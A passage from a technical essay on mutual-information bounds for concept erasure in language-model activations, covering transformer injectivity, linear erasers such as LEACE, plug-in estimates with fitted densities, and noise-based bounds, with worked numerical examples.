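Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a large mixed corpus and computer code, and compared all roughly 5 billion pairs. They counted two activations as identical if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no such pair. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest activations with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions among what the paper counts as more than 343 billion pairs per model.

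The SIPIT algorithm recovers a text from its activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the activation matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the activations at all positions of a layer, and finding an efficient algorithm that uses only the last position is still an open problem.

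#### Where the theorem stops

One can deliberately create a collision, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. Rounding can also cause collisions, and the theorem doesn't cover rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights to 4 or 8 bits and still found no collisions. In the three models for which they compared precisions, the closest pairs were further apart at reduced precision than at full precision.

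Rounding the activations themselves is a harsher test. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) applies it to Llama-3 and Qwen models and finds no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a small number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers.

The same paper extends the theorem to every layer separately. At each layer, either some pair of texts gets the same vector whatever the weights are, or almost all settings of the weights give every text a different vector. The input embeddings fall into the first case, because before any attention step the last token's vector depends only on that token and its position, so texts of equal length with the same last token share it. The paper's formal scope narrowly excludes ReLU networks. It also excludes clipped gradients and low-precision training updates, which are common in practice.

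The theorem cannot hold exactly on a computer for long texts. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, strings of about 3,900 tokens or more outnumber those values, so some of them must share a vector. But nearly all of these strings are gibberish that nobody would write, and mutual information depends only on texts that occur.

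A few collisions, where different texts produce the same activation, would not change the information much. Suppose the text determines a binary label C. The activation A leaves uncertainty about C only for texts that share an activation with a text of the other label, and that uncertainty is at most 1 bit for each. If 1% of texts share an activation in this way, H(C|A) is at most 0.01 bits.

### The information equals what the text says about the label

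If no two texts share an activation, we can recover the text from the activation, and the data processing inequality applies in both directions. Computing the activation cannot add information about the label, and neither can recovering the text, so

I(C;A) = I(C;T)

Pimentel and colleagues proved this equation for BERT. They defended their assumption of no collisions by noting that even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would almost surely all be different. The 2025 theorem covers only decoder-only models, so the result for BERT still needs the assumption.

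I(C;T) depends only on the texts and labels, not on the network. If a rule reads the label off the text, for example by checking whether a biography contains "she" or "he", the text determines the label and I(C;T) equals H(C). *MUtE* defines concept labels this way. If the label comes from elsewhere, such as the author's age in a questionnaire, the text may not fully determine it, and I(C;T) is then lower than H(C) by the remaining uncertainty, H(C|T). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about the representation from a perfect probe, only about language.

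When each activation comes from only one text, the missing density ratio p(a|c)/p(a) also simplifies to p(c|t)/p(c). Evaluating the ratio at an activation is then the same task as labelling the text that produced it.

### After a linear eraser

An erasure map is also a deterministic function, so we can again ask when it gives two texts the same vector.

For the erased activation to carry no information about the label, each erased vector must come from texts of every label, in the same proportions as in the whole population. A map that gives every text a different vector removes no information about the label. If the text determines a balanced binary label, the information can fall to 0.1 bits only if at least 90% of texts share a vector with a text of the other label.

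For a binary label, LEACE removes a single direction from the 768-dimensional activation. Two texts then end up with the same activation only if their original activations differ exactly along that direction. The 7,200 training texts of Avitan and colleagues form about 26 million pairs. A direction chosen at random would not be parallel to the difference vector of any pair, with probability 1.

Four made-up texts show what is left. Their activations have two coordinates:

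| Text | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (1, 0.3) |
| 2 | +1 | (1, −0.7) |
| 3 | −1 | (−1, 0.2) |
| 4 | −1 | (−1, −0.6) |

The first coordinate is the label. LEACE removes it, and the second coordinate then has a mean of −0.2 in both classes, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. But the four remaining numbers are all different, so a lookup table still gives the label every time, and the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after erasure.

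This is an argument, not a theorem, because LEACE computes its direction from the activations and their labels to match how the concept is encoded, rather than choosing it at random. If every text had a counterpart that differed only in the concept, and their activations always differed by the same vector, removing that direction would give both texts the same activation. *MUtE* builds on the observation that language models often encode concepts roughly this way. However, its method follows the first shift with a series of nonlinear corrections to make the class distributions match, which would be unnecessary if the shift were exact.

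A proof modeled on the injectivity theorem would have to show that, for every pair of texts, some setting of the weights gives them different activations after erasure. It would also have to account for the eraser's dependence on the weights. Avitan and colleagues' nonlinear probes recovered much of the label after LEACE, which also suggests that texts remain distinguishable after erasure.

If the argument is right, the information after linear erasure is still close to H(C) whenever the text determines the label. Every valid upper bound must then be close to H(C) or above it, so the trivial bound H(C) is nearly the best possible. The same could hold for smooth nonlinear erasers. If the encoder of Simai and colleagues gives every text a different vector and the biography determines the gender label, the erased activations carry all 0.996 bits, although the probe's accuracy was only 56%.

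### What erasure papers assume instead

Concept erasure research often treats zero mutual information as the ideal, so it has to give the activations a distribution for which that ideal makes sense. Three recent papers do this in different ways.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that the activations come from a finite set. Its example is word embeddings, which form a finite set because English has a finite number of words. p(a|c) is then a table that we can fill in by counting words, so we can compute every term in I(C;A).

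For this setting, the paper also shows that a perfectly erased version of the representation X can keep at most H(X|C) bits about X. Since the paper assumes that different labels never share a representation, this limit equals H(X) − H(C), so erasing a one-bit concept from a 300-bit representation need not remove more than 1 bit. An eraser could achieve this by pairing equally likely representations, one from each class, and mapping each pair to its own vector.

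Running text is harder, because the table would need the probability of every text that could occur.

**A discrete hidden factor.** Simai and colleagues assume that X is an injective function of the concept C and a hidden variable U, which is independent of C and contains everything else. X therefore determines C, so I(C;X) = H(C) before erasure. They admit that independence is an idealisation. If U is related to C, as a person's profession can be to gender, keeping all of U also keeps some information about C. In their simulation, small departures from independence did only a little damage.

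The paper states its entropy results only for discrete variables, because a continuous version would need more measure theory. It adds that this doesn't restrict the method in practice, since the method runs on continuous vectors. The guarantees also require the erased vector to be exactly independent of the label, and the paper says that training is not guaranteed to achieve this.

Training minimises an estimate of HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence that is zero only under independence. But HSIC can be small even when the mutual information is not. With a wide kernel, which treats nearby points as almost identical, the four erased numbers in the example above would have an HSIC with the label close to zero, though they carry a full bit of information about it.

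*MUtE* assumes that the activations of each class have a continuous density with no empty regions. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that texts actually map to point masses and assumes that something smooths them, such as a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bell curve on each activation.

The width of the bell curves then determines the measured information about the label. In the four-text example, the erased coordinate's values form two pairs, each with one text from each class, 0.1 apart. The information is 1.000 bits with a width of 0.01, 0.486 bits with 0.05, and about 0.16 bits with 0.1, although the texts and the eraser are the same. Rounding the erased coordinate to the nearest whole number would reduce the information to zero, because texts 1 and 3 would both become 0 and texts 2 and 4 would both become −1.

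Nash and colleagues also object on practical grounds that kernel density estimates get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. They cite a finding that such estimates greatly underestimate the log-likelihood of simple models of image patches as small as 6 × 6 pixels, even with very many samples.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that the classes never overlap, while *MUtE* says that overlap is inevitable for continuous high-dimensional representations. Smoothing also explains this apparent disagreement. Without it, the distributions are spikes that overlap only where two texts share an activation, but smoothed densities that are positive everywhere always overlap.

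If we smooth the activations only for the analysis, the network's later layers still receive the original ones. Smoothing is a form of processing, so the smoothed activation carries no more information about the label than the original. An upper bound on the smoothed activation's information about the label is therefore not an upper bound on I(C;A), unless we add the noise to the activations that the network uses.

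### Readers with limited means

Another reply is that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure, because it counts information that nobody could extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses the example of a document and its encrypted version, which have the same mutual information with the document's topic. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from the data processing inequality that probing may make little sense. *Conditional probing* concludes instead that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) also notes that the relationship between a representation and a label can be arbitrarily complex without directly affecting the conditional entropy.

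Both papers use V-information, which Xu and others proposed in 2020. It replaces the best possible reader with the best one in a chosen family V, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size:

I_V(A→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|A)

H_V(C|A) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family V can reach given the activation, and H_V(C) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals the ordinary mutual information I(C;A). If V is smaller but can still output the label frequencies, I_V is at most I(C;A), because restricting the predictors can only raise H_V(C|A).

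*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead defines Bayesian mutual information, which measures how much information a rational agent could extract when it knows the true distribution only partially. The paper proves that this quantity does not obey the data processing inequality, so processing a representation can make more of its information available to the agent.

These measures suit erasure in practice better than mutual information does. LEACE's guarantee amounts to zero V-information for linear probes, and probe accuracies are rough estimates of V-information for larger families. Upper bounds are also easier to obtain. Training a logistic probe is a convex problem, so we can be sure of finding the best probe in the family on a given dataset. We can't be sure of this with a general neural network, because training may stop at a poor solution.

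But the guarantee may fail at the next layer. In the four-text example, the erased coordinate has zero V-information for logistic probes. If the next layer adds 0.2 to it and squares the result, the coordinate becomes 0.25 for both texts with label +1 and 0.16 for both texts with label −1. A logistic probe can then separate the classes perfectly, so the V-information is 1 bit.

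## What happens when a fitted conditional replaces the unknown one

When p(a|c) is unknown, we can estimate it by fitting a Gaussian, a mixture or a normalising flow to the activations of each class. Using the fitted density q(a|c) in place of p(a|c) in a bound's formula gives a plug-in estimate. The estimate is easy to compute, but it can be above or below I(C;A), and we can't tell which from the data.

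### Two errors with opposite signs

Suppose we fit a density q(a|c) to each class and, separately, a density q(a) to all the activations together. The plug-in estimate is

Î = E[log q(a|c) / q(a)]

As before, a substitute in the numerator lowers the average log ratio and a substitute in the denominator raises it. Together the two errors give an exact identity:

Î = I(C;A) + KL(p(a) || q(a)) − Σ_c p(c) KL(p(a|c) || q(a|c))

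We can call the two divergences the marginal error and the conditional error. Cheng and colleagues derive the identity in a proof about their bounds. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) states it for any normalised fitted densities. For such densities, the difference between the two errors determines the bias of the estimate.

In the noisy coin example, the true information is 0.531 bits and a 70/30 marginal has an error of 0.126 bits. If the report agrees with the coin 80% of the time under the fitted conditional, the conditional's error is 0.053 bits and the estimate is 0.604 bits, which is too high. If they agree 60% of the time, the error is 0.327 bits and the estimate is 0.330 bits, which is too low.

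The estimate is an upper bound only when the marginal error is at least as large as the conditional error, and we can measure neither. The marginal error is the average of −log q(a) minus the entropy of the activations. We can estimate the average from fresh samples, but the entropy depends on the unknown p(a). The conditional error likewise depends on the entropy within each class. If we knew both entropies, we could subtract them to get I(C;A) and would not need a bound. We can therefore use held-out likelihood to tell which of two fitted densities is better, but not how far either one is from the true density.

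For deterministic activations, both errors are infinite. Rounding the activations to a grid makes both errors finite, but in 768 dimensions each can still be thousands of bits, and the estimate depends only on the small difference between them.

#### Fresh samples do not restore the guarantee

When the conditional is known, splitting the data is enough to keep the bound valid. A fitted conditional adds an error that makes the estimate too low, and splitting the data does not remove this error.

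Suppose the activations are standard normal noise in 768 dimensions and the labels are coin flips, so the true mutual information is zero. We fit one Gaussian to 3,600 activations from each class and another to all 7,200, each with its own mean and full covariance matrix. On fresh samples, the conditional error averages about 60 nats and the marginal error about 25, so the estimate is about −35 nats. On the training samples, the same densities give about +23 nats. The true densities are Gaussian, so all of the error comes from having too few samples.

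A deliberately poor q(a) could make the marginal error larger than the conditional error. For the same noise, a q(a) with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1 adds about 2,000 bits. The estimate is then very likely an upper bound, but a useless one for a one-bit label. A useful estimate must lie between I(C;A) and H(C), so the marginal error must exceed the conditional error by less than H(C|A), which is at most 1 bit for a binary label. If the activation still determines the label after erasure, H(C|A) is zero and no estimate can meet this condition.

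If we could prove that the conditional error was at most ε, then Î + ε would be a valid upper bound. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* proves limits of this kind that hold with high probability, but only under assumptions about the densities. For a one-bit label, ε would also have to be well below 1 bit for the bound to be useful, and in the noise example the conditional error was about 60 nats.

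### Taking the marginal from the fitted class densities

Fitting q(a) separately seems wasteful, because the class densities already imply a marginal:

q(a) = Σ_c p(c) q(a|c)

This choice removes the ambiguity about the direction of the error, but it gives a lower bound. By Bayes' rule, the fitted densities define a classifier,

q(c|a) = p(c) q(a|c) / q(a)

so the ratio q(a|c)/q(a) equals q(c|a)/p(c). Substituting this into the plug-in formula gives

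Î = H(C) − cross-entropy of q(c|a)

Any probe gives this lower bound. The probe here is a generative classifier, which models the distribution of activations in each class and then applies Bayes' rule, whereas a logistic probe models the label probabilities directly. With a Gaussian for each class, the generative classifier is quadratic discriminant analysis.

The error identity leads to the same conclusion. We can split the divergence from the true joint distribution, p(c)p(a|c), to the fitted one, p(c)q(a|c), in two ways. Splitting by label first gives the conditional error. Splitting by activation first gives the marginal error plus the classifier's gap, which is the average of KL(p(c|a) || q(c|a)). The conditional error is therefore never smaller than the marginal error.

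In the noisy coin example, the fitted conditional that assumes 60% agreement implies a 50/50 marginal, which happens to be correct. Using this marginal removes the marginal error but lowers the estimate from 0.330 bits to 0.204, further below the true 0.531.

Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026), in *ML-PWS*, prove the same result for a different purpose. They want to know how much information a system's response, such as the firing of retinal neurons, carries about a signal that varies over time, such as a moving bar. They train a network to predict the response given the signal, then average the network's conditional density over the signal's distribution to get the marginal. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the gap is the average divergence between the true distribution of signals given the response and the one the network implies.

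Their proof requires the marginal to be the exact average of the fitted conditional over the true input distribution, which they know because the experimenter controls the signal. They also state that one cannot derive a bound if a separately trained network supplies the marginal.

A concept label nearly satisfies this condition, because the average over labels is a short sum and we can estimate the label frequencies by counting. Errors in these frequencies can raise the estimate above I(C;A), but by no more than the divergence between the true and counted frequencies. For a balanced label and 7,200 texts, that divergence is typically about 0.0001 bits. The estimate is therefore a lower bound for practical purposes, and poorly fitted densities can make it negative.

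Reinhardt and colleagues also tested McAllester and Stratos's difference-of-entropies estimator, which trains a separate network for the marginal. In one simulated system, the response at each step was Gaussian given the signal but not without it. The marginal network could only produce Gaussian steps, so its error was larger and the estimate was too high. In another system, the estimate levelled off above the true value as the training set grew. Both overestimates are still valid upper bounds, but Reinhardt and colleagues note that the estimator can also be too low.

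Their method stayed below the true value even when they gave it a deliberately wrong model that ignored the correlation between two outputs. So a poor fit does not invalidate a lower bound built this way. We know of no equally simple choice of q(a) that guarantees a useful upper bound.

### A label that fitted Gaussians cannot detect

Both problems occur in a small example. The activation has three coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The label is the product of the three signs. Anyone who knows this rule can compute the label from the activation, so the activation carries 1 bit of information about the label.

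These are the sign patterns in each class:

| Label | Four equally likely patterns |
|---|---|
| +1 | (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −), (−, −, +) |
| −1 | (−, −, −), (−, +, +), (+, −, +), (+, +, −) |

In both classes, each coordinate is positive in two patterns and negative in two, so the mean is zero. Any two coordinates have the same sign in two patterns and opposite signs in the other two, so the correlations are zero as well. The classes have the same mean and the same covariance matrix. (Two signs would not be enough for this. If the label were the product of two signs, the coordinates would be positively correlated in one class and negatively correlated in the other, and fitted Gaussians would detect it.)

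With unlimited data, the best-fitting Gaussian is the same for each class and for all the activations together, with mean zero and variance 1.0001 in every coordinate. The ratio q(a|c)/q(a) is therefore 1 everywhere, and the plug-in estimate is 0 bits, whether we fit the marginal separately or compute it from the class densities. The leave-one-out formula also gives 0, because every conditional in its mixture is the same. The bound H(C), which needs no fitted density, gives 1 bit, the correct value.

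The error identity shows how the estimate reaches zero:

| Noise | True information | Marginal error | Conditional error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 16.93 bits | 17.93 bits | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 bit | 26.90 bits | 27.90 bits | 0 |

Now suppose that coin flips assign the labels instead. The true information is then zero, but the class means, covariances, fitted Gaussians and average log-likelihoods on fresh data are the same as before. We would report 0 bits in both cases, and no statistic computed from the fitted densities and those log-likelihoods could distinguish the two cases.

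A more flexible density, a mixture of four Gaussians per class, fits the patterns in this example and gives an estimate close to 1 bit. But with 20 signs instead of three, each class has 524,288 patterns, and 7,200 training activations cover less than 1% of the patterns in both classes combined. Any 19 of the coordinates have the same distribution in both classes, so a model must use all 20 together to detect the difference. A model with a suitable structure might still learn the rule. A model that doesn't learn it loses only 1 bit of log-likelihood per activation, which would be easy to overlook in a density fitted to hundreds of dimensions.

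Real activations may not encode gender as a product of signs, but an eraser can still lead to this failure by removing the differences its designers chose to measure. LEACE makes the class means equal, so Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix would then give an estimate of zero, whatever other information remained. If an eraser also makes the covariances equal, Gaussians with separate covariance matrices give zero too. The estimate shows that the eraser worked as designed, but it does not measure the information that remains.

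### The variational bounds of 2020

Cheng and colleagues wanted to minimise mutual information when p(y|x) is unknown, so they trained a network q(y|x) by maximum likelihood and used it in place of p(y|x) in the KL and leave-one-out upper bounds. They call the results variational versions of the two bounds and state that neither is still guaranteed to be an upper bound.

The paper gives conditions under which the guarantee still holds. The KL version is an upper bound if the conditional error is at most the marginal error, as in the identity above. The leave-one-out version is an upper bound if the conditional error is at most the average divergence from p(y) to the mixture of the other samples' fitted conditionals. The paper argues that a good enough network will meet these conditions, but the conditional error can be small and still exceed the quantity it is compared with.

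The leave-one-out condition also becomes harder to meet as the batch grows, because the mixture approaches the exact marginal of the fitted conditional and the estimate approaches the lower bound that Reinhardt and colleagues describe. A larger batch tightens the leave-one-out bound when the conditional is known, but with a fitted conditional the estimate eventually falls below the true information unless that conditional implies the correct distribution of x given y.

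Cheng and colleagues tested the variational bounds on the correlated Gaussian vectors that Poole and colleagues had used, with a batch size of 64 and true mutual information from 2 to 10 nats. They trained on 4,000 batches at each value. The fitted conditional was a Gaussian whose mean and variance came from a small network, and the true conditional in this task is also Gaussian. They also ran the cubic version of the task.

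The leave-one-out estimates were above the truth and had a small bias. The KL version had such a large bias that its results appear in the supplement. The lower bounds were mostly below the truth, as expected.

This does not show that a fitted conditional is harmless. At 10 nats, a leave-one-out mixture needs around 22,000 samples to approximate the marginal well, and the batch had 64. A batch that small makes the estimate too high even with the exact conditional, which can hide a downward error from the fitted one.

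CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio bound from the same paper, needs the same conditional and is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound when a fitted one replaces it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning*, nevertheless describe a CLUB estimate with a fitted conditional as a "tight upper bound" on the information shared by features from different sources, such as sound and video.

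#### Domain adaptation

One experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to concept erasure. It tested domain adaptation, where we have labelled images from one dataset and want a classifier that works on unlabelled images from another. They trained one encoder to capture the content of an image and another to capture which dataset it came from, and minimised the mutual information between the two codes. The conditional density of one code given the other is unknown, so every upper bound needed a fitted density.

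The table gives the accuracy on the second dataset, in percent. All four datasets contain images of digits.

| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.9 | 76.7 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| KL version | 76.4 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 81.5 |
| Leave-one-out version | 76.2 | 96.3 | 93.9 | failed |
| Three lower bounds (range) | 83.3 to 88.4 | 98.1 to 98.3 | 91.1 to 94.8 | 83.4 to 86.5 |

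The two variational upper bounds did worse than all three lower bounds on most of these tasks, although minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that mutual information falls. The exception is USPS to MNIST, where the KL version did better than all three. In the SVHN task, the training loss of the leave-one-out version did not decrease, which the paper attributes to numerical instability. Accuracy on a new dataset is only indirect evidence about mutual information, so we can't tell from these results whether the estimates were too high or too low.

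#### Why the Gaussian test does not carry over to activations

The Gaussian test was favourable in several ways. The family of fitted densities contained the true conditional, whereas no family is known to contain the distribution of activations within a class. The test also used vectors of 20 dimensions and 256,000 sample pairs at each true value, in 4,000 batches. Avitan and colleagues had 7,200 training activations in 768 to 5,376 dimensions.

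The required precision also differs. An error of 1 nat matters little when the true value is 10 nats, but it is larger than the entropy of a binary label, which is at most 0.69 nats. Cheng and colleagues could check whether their estimates fell above or below the true information because there is a formula for it when the variables are correlated Gaussians, but no such formula exists for erased activations.

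An eraser trained to minimise the estimate can lower it either by removing information or by moving information into a form that the fitted density misses. Cheng and colleagues refit the conditional at every training step to keep up with the changing codes, but this helps only with differences that the fitted family can represent.

### Density estimators in recent benchmarks

Newer density models are more flexible than the Gaussian networks of 2020, and recent papers have tested some of them on problems with known answers. *MIST* (2025) reviews earlier estimators that fit densities with variational autoencoders or normalising flows, and notes that these estimators need many samples and capture complex structure poorly.

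Foresti and colleagues explain that when the joint and marginal densities are fitted separately, the fitted marginals usually disagree with those implied by the fitted joint, which can introduce a large bias. If we take the marginals from the fitted joint instead, the error is at most the divergence from the true joint to the fitted one, but we can't measure that divergence either. When both marginals come from the fit, the error can have either sign. For a concept label with known frequencies, only the activation's marginal comes from the fit, and the estimate is again a lower bound.

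In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) instead use flows to transform each variable until its own distribution is uniform, then fit a density to the dependence that remains between the two. This remaining density is called a copula, and the average of its logarithm is the mutual information.

The paper shows that if the transformations are perfect, the error equals the divergence from the true copula to the fitted one. This error always lowers the estimate, because the fitted copula replaces the true density inside an average logarithm. Imperfect transformations add a second error that raises the estimate. More accurate marginal transformations therefore remove the error that is harmless to an upper bound and leave the one that can make the bound fail.

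Their tests include embeddings of film reviews from two language models. They took 4,000 pairs, compressed each embedding to 16 dimensions, and computed the true values numerically. The table compares their mixture of Gaussian copulas with a flow method that assumes a single Gaussian dependence, and with MINE, a neural lower bound that fits no density.

| Embeddings | True value | Single Gaussian dependence | Mixture of copulas | MINE |
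|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 2.1 | 0.91 | 2.01 | 1.83 |
| Llama-3 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 1.5 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| BERT | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

All these estimates are below the true value, and the single Gaussian captures only about half of the information. The single Gaussian's gap was larger on synthetic images of rectangles, where the true value was 7 and it gave 1.54. The mixture does much better on the embeddings because it can represent more kinds of dependence.

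As with smoothing, even a valid upper bound on the information in the compressed activation would not be an upper bound for the activation that the rest of the network uses. Chen and colleagues found that their compression lost almost nothing, but an autoencoder can discard a faint trace of an erased concept with little effect on its reconstruction error.

Diffusion-based estimators are the most flexible generative methods in the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues. They need the most samples and tend to overestimate when data are scarce, but they can also greatly underestimate. On 64-dimensional correlated Gaussian vectors with a true mutual information of 128 nats, one such estimator gave about 100 nats. When the benchmark transformed each coordinate to a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the same estimator gave only about 50.

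Their experiment with image embeddings is closer to the setting of activations. They paired CIFAR-10 images by class, so they knew the true mutual information, and used embeddings from a trained network. With 16 dimensions, one diffusion-based estimator was off by at most 0.23 nats, while another was off by 4 nats even when the true mutual information was zero. With 512 dimensions, both failed because of numerical instability, while the lower bounds computed by training a classifier were within 0.05 nats of the true value.

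That result favours probes over fitted densities when the label is easy to read from the embedding, as it was here. The choice of estimator can change both the size and the sign of the error, and we cannot use a benchmark with a known answer to determine which error we have on activations whose true information is unknown.

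## Making the conditional known by adding noise or controlling the data

We can sometimes choose a density instead of fitting one, which helps because we cannot check a fitted density closely enough for a one-bit label. If we add random noise to the activation, we know the noisy activation's density given the text. If we generate the texts ourselves, we can know how probable each text is under each label. We can also round the activation into so few cells that we can estimate their probabilities by counting.

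### Noise gives the activation a known density

Take the erased activation f(A) and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of its d coordinates:

A′ = f(A) + noise

Given a text t, A′ follows a Gaussian centred on that text's erased activation. We can evaluate p(a′|t) at any point because we get the centre by running the network and we chose σ. The KL, leave-one-out and blended bounds therefore apply, with the text as X and A′ as Y.

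Nash and colleagues write the KL bound for this case in terms of differential entropy h, the version of entropy for continuous variables. Once we know the text, only the noise is still random, so

I(T;A′) = h(A′) − h(noise)

The entropy of the noise has a formula, and replacing the unknown h(A′) with the cross-entropy of a density q gives the upper bound, as before. Nash and colleagues suggested a neural autoregressive density for q and knew of no earlier attempt to use one.

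The label can influence A′ only through the text, so I(C;A′) ≤ I(T;A′) by the data processing inequality. An upper bound on I(T;A′) is therefore also an upper bound on I(C;A′). Alternatively, we can try to measure I(C;A′) directly.

### Bounding the information about the whole text

With a Gaussian q, the bound is the one from the label example, now summed over d coordinates:

I(T;A′) ≤ (d/2) log(1 + SNR)

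Here SNR is the variance of the activation divided by σ², assumed to be the same in every coordinate. The table shows the bound for d = 4,096.

| Noise, in standard deviations of the activation | SNR per coordinate | Bound, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 29.4 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.30 |
| 172 | 0.000034 | 0.10 |

For a one-bit label, the bound is uninformative until the noise's standard deviation is about 54 times the activation's. Lowering the bound to 0.1 bits requires a ratio of about 172.

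Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the bound somewhat. If 1% of the directions held all the variance, the bound would fall from 29.4 bits to about 20.5.

A better q would not help much, because the noisy vector really does contain a lot of information about the text. If the 4,096 coordinates are independent and Gaussian, and the noise is ten times their standard deviation, the bound of 29.4 bits is exact. Although each coordinate reveals almost nothing, together they would let us pick the right text from a list of 7,200 about 98% of the time, by choosing the one whose activation is nearest to the noisy vector.

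*Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy, 2018) derives entropy limits that turn the formula into a guaranteed bound, like the earlier one for vectors of limited length. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, the bound is (d/2) log(1 + 1/σ²), whatever the texts are.

Lowering this bound to 0.1 bits also defeats the purpose of erasure, because the noisy activation would then carry at most 0.1 bits about anything in the text and be nearly as useless as a constant vector.

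### Estimating the label's information directly

To limit information about the label while keeping other information, we need the class densities p(a′|c). Each one is an average of known Gaussians over all the texts with label c. We cannot list all those texts, but we can average the Gaussians centred on the activations of a sample of them, which gives a Gaussian mixture that we can evaluate anywhere. This mixture is the exact density if we draw a text at random from the sample, but only an approximation for the population.

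Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy built their estimator for a label and a noisy hidden layer in this way:

1. Run n labelled inputs through the network and collect the layer's values before the last noise is added.
2. Form the mixture of Gaussians centred on all n values, and a separate mixture for each label.
3. Compute each mixture's entropy by drawing noise around the centres and averaging the log density.
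4. Subtract the average entropy of the label mixtures, weighted by the label frequencies, from the entropy of the full mixture.

Their upper bound on the estimator's error includes the error for the full mixture, the error in the counted label frequencies, and the error for the rarest label. We can avoid the frequency error by choosing how many texts of each label to use.

This estimator needs no fitted density. It uses the known noise and the layer's clean values, whereas general-purpose entropy estimators use only noisy samples. In simulations with 5 to 15 dimensions, it converged faster than the general-purpose estimators.

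#### How the number of samples grows with dimension

A later paper by Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, proves that the error of each entropy estimate shrinks as c^d/√n, where c is a constant, d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples. The error falls with n as fast as the error of an ordinary average, but it grows exponentially with d. The paper also proves that no estimator can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, although the growth is slower when there is more noise.

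In the paper's example, coordinates lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has σ = 0.1. For the least favourable distributions, the bias is then negligible only if the number of samples n is at least 2^(0.99d), which is about 900 million for 30 dimensions and far more than anyone could collect for 768.

Even a billion samples may guarantee little. The 2018 paper evaluated its error limit at σ = 1 with that many:

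| Dimensions | Limit on the average error, nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 4.02 |

A balanced binary label has only 0.69 nats of entropy, so at 10 dimensions the guarantee is already too weak. (The 2019 paper improved the rate, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic.)

In practice, people use fewer samples than the theory requires. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the layers of a small network, at most 10 neurons wide, reveal about the input. Their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, but they used 4 million and found that adding more did not change the results. The 2018 paper on entropy warns, however, that no empirical test for the bias exists, and that estimates can agree with each other without being close to the true value.

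#### The direction of the error

For an upper bound, it matters more whether the estimate is too high or too low. We can show that the mixture estimate is too high on average if we fix the number of texts for each label in proportion to the label's frequency.

Suppose we pick one of the sampled texts at random and show someone its noisy activation. Also showing them the full list of sampled texts, with activations and labels, can only help them guess the label. The list alone carries no information about the picked text's label, because the number of texts per label was fixed in advance. So, averaged over lists, the information that the noisy activation gives about the label when the list is known is at least I(C;A′). The mixture formula computes exactly this information for each list, so its average over lists is an upper bound on I(C;A′).

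The excess can be large. If coin flips assign the labels, the true information is zero. But with 3,600 texts per label, activations with 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, and noise ten times their standard deviation, the mixture estimate is about 0.95 bits, because the noisy vector can nearly always be matched to its text on the list.

With more noise, the estimate becomes useful. For Gaussian activations whose distribution is the same in both classes, the average excess is at most

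[(1 + SNR)^d − 1] / n nats

where n is the number of texts per label. At 30 standard deviations of noise, this is 0.026 nats, or 0.037 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the bound on the whole text. The same noise level thus gives an uninformative bound by one method and limits accuracy to about 61% by the other.

If A′ carries I bits about the text, (1 + SNR)^d equals 2^(2I), so each extra bit requires four times as many texts to keep the same guarantee. With a few thousand texts, we can verify that a label has been erased only if the noisy activation carries no more than a few bits about the text in total. That is enough for a coarse topic but not for most of what a language model does with a sentence.

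The same mixtures also give a lower bound if we evaluate them on noisy activations of fresh texts, since they then act as a generative classifier. If the two bounds are far apart, as they are in the coin-flip example at 10 standard deviations, the sample of texts is too small to determine the mutual information.

### The network has to use the noisy activation

All of these figures describe A′ and, as with activations smoothed only for the analysis, do not limit the information in the original. If the later layers still receive f(A), that input can carry a full bit even when the upper bound for A′ is 0.1 bits.

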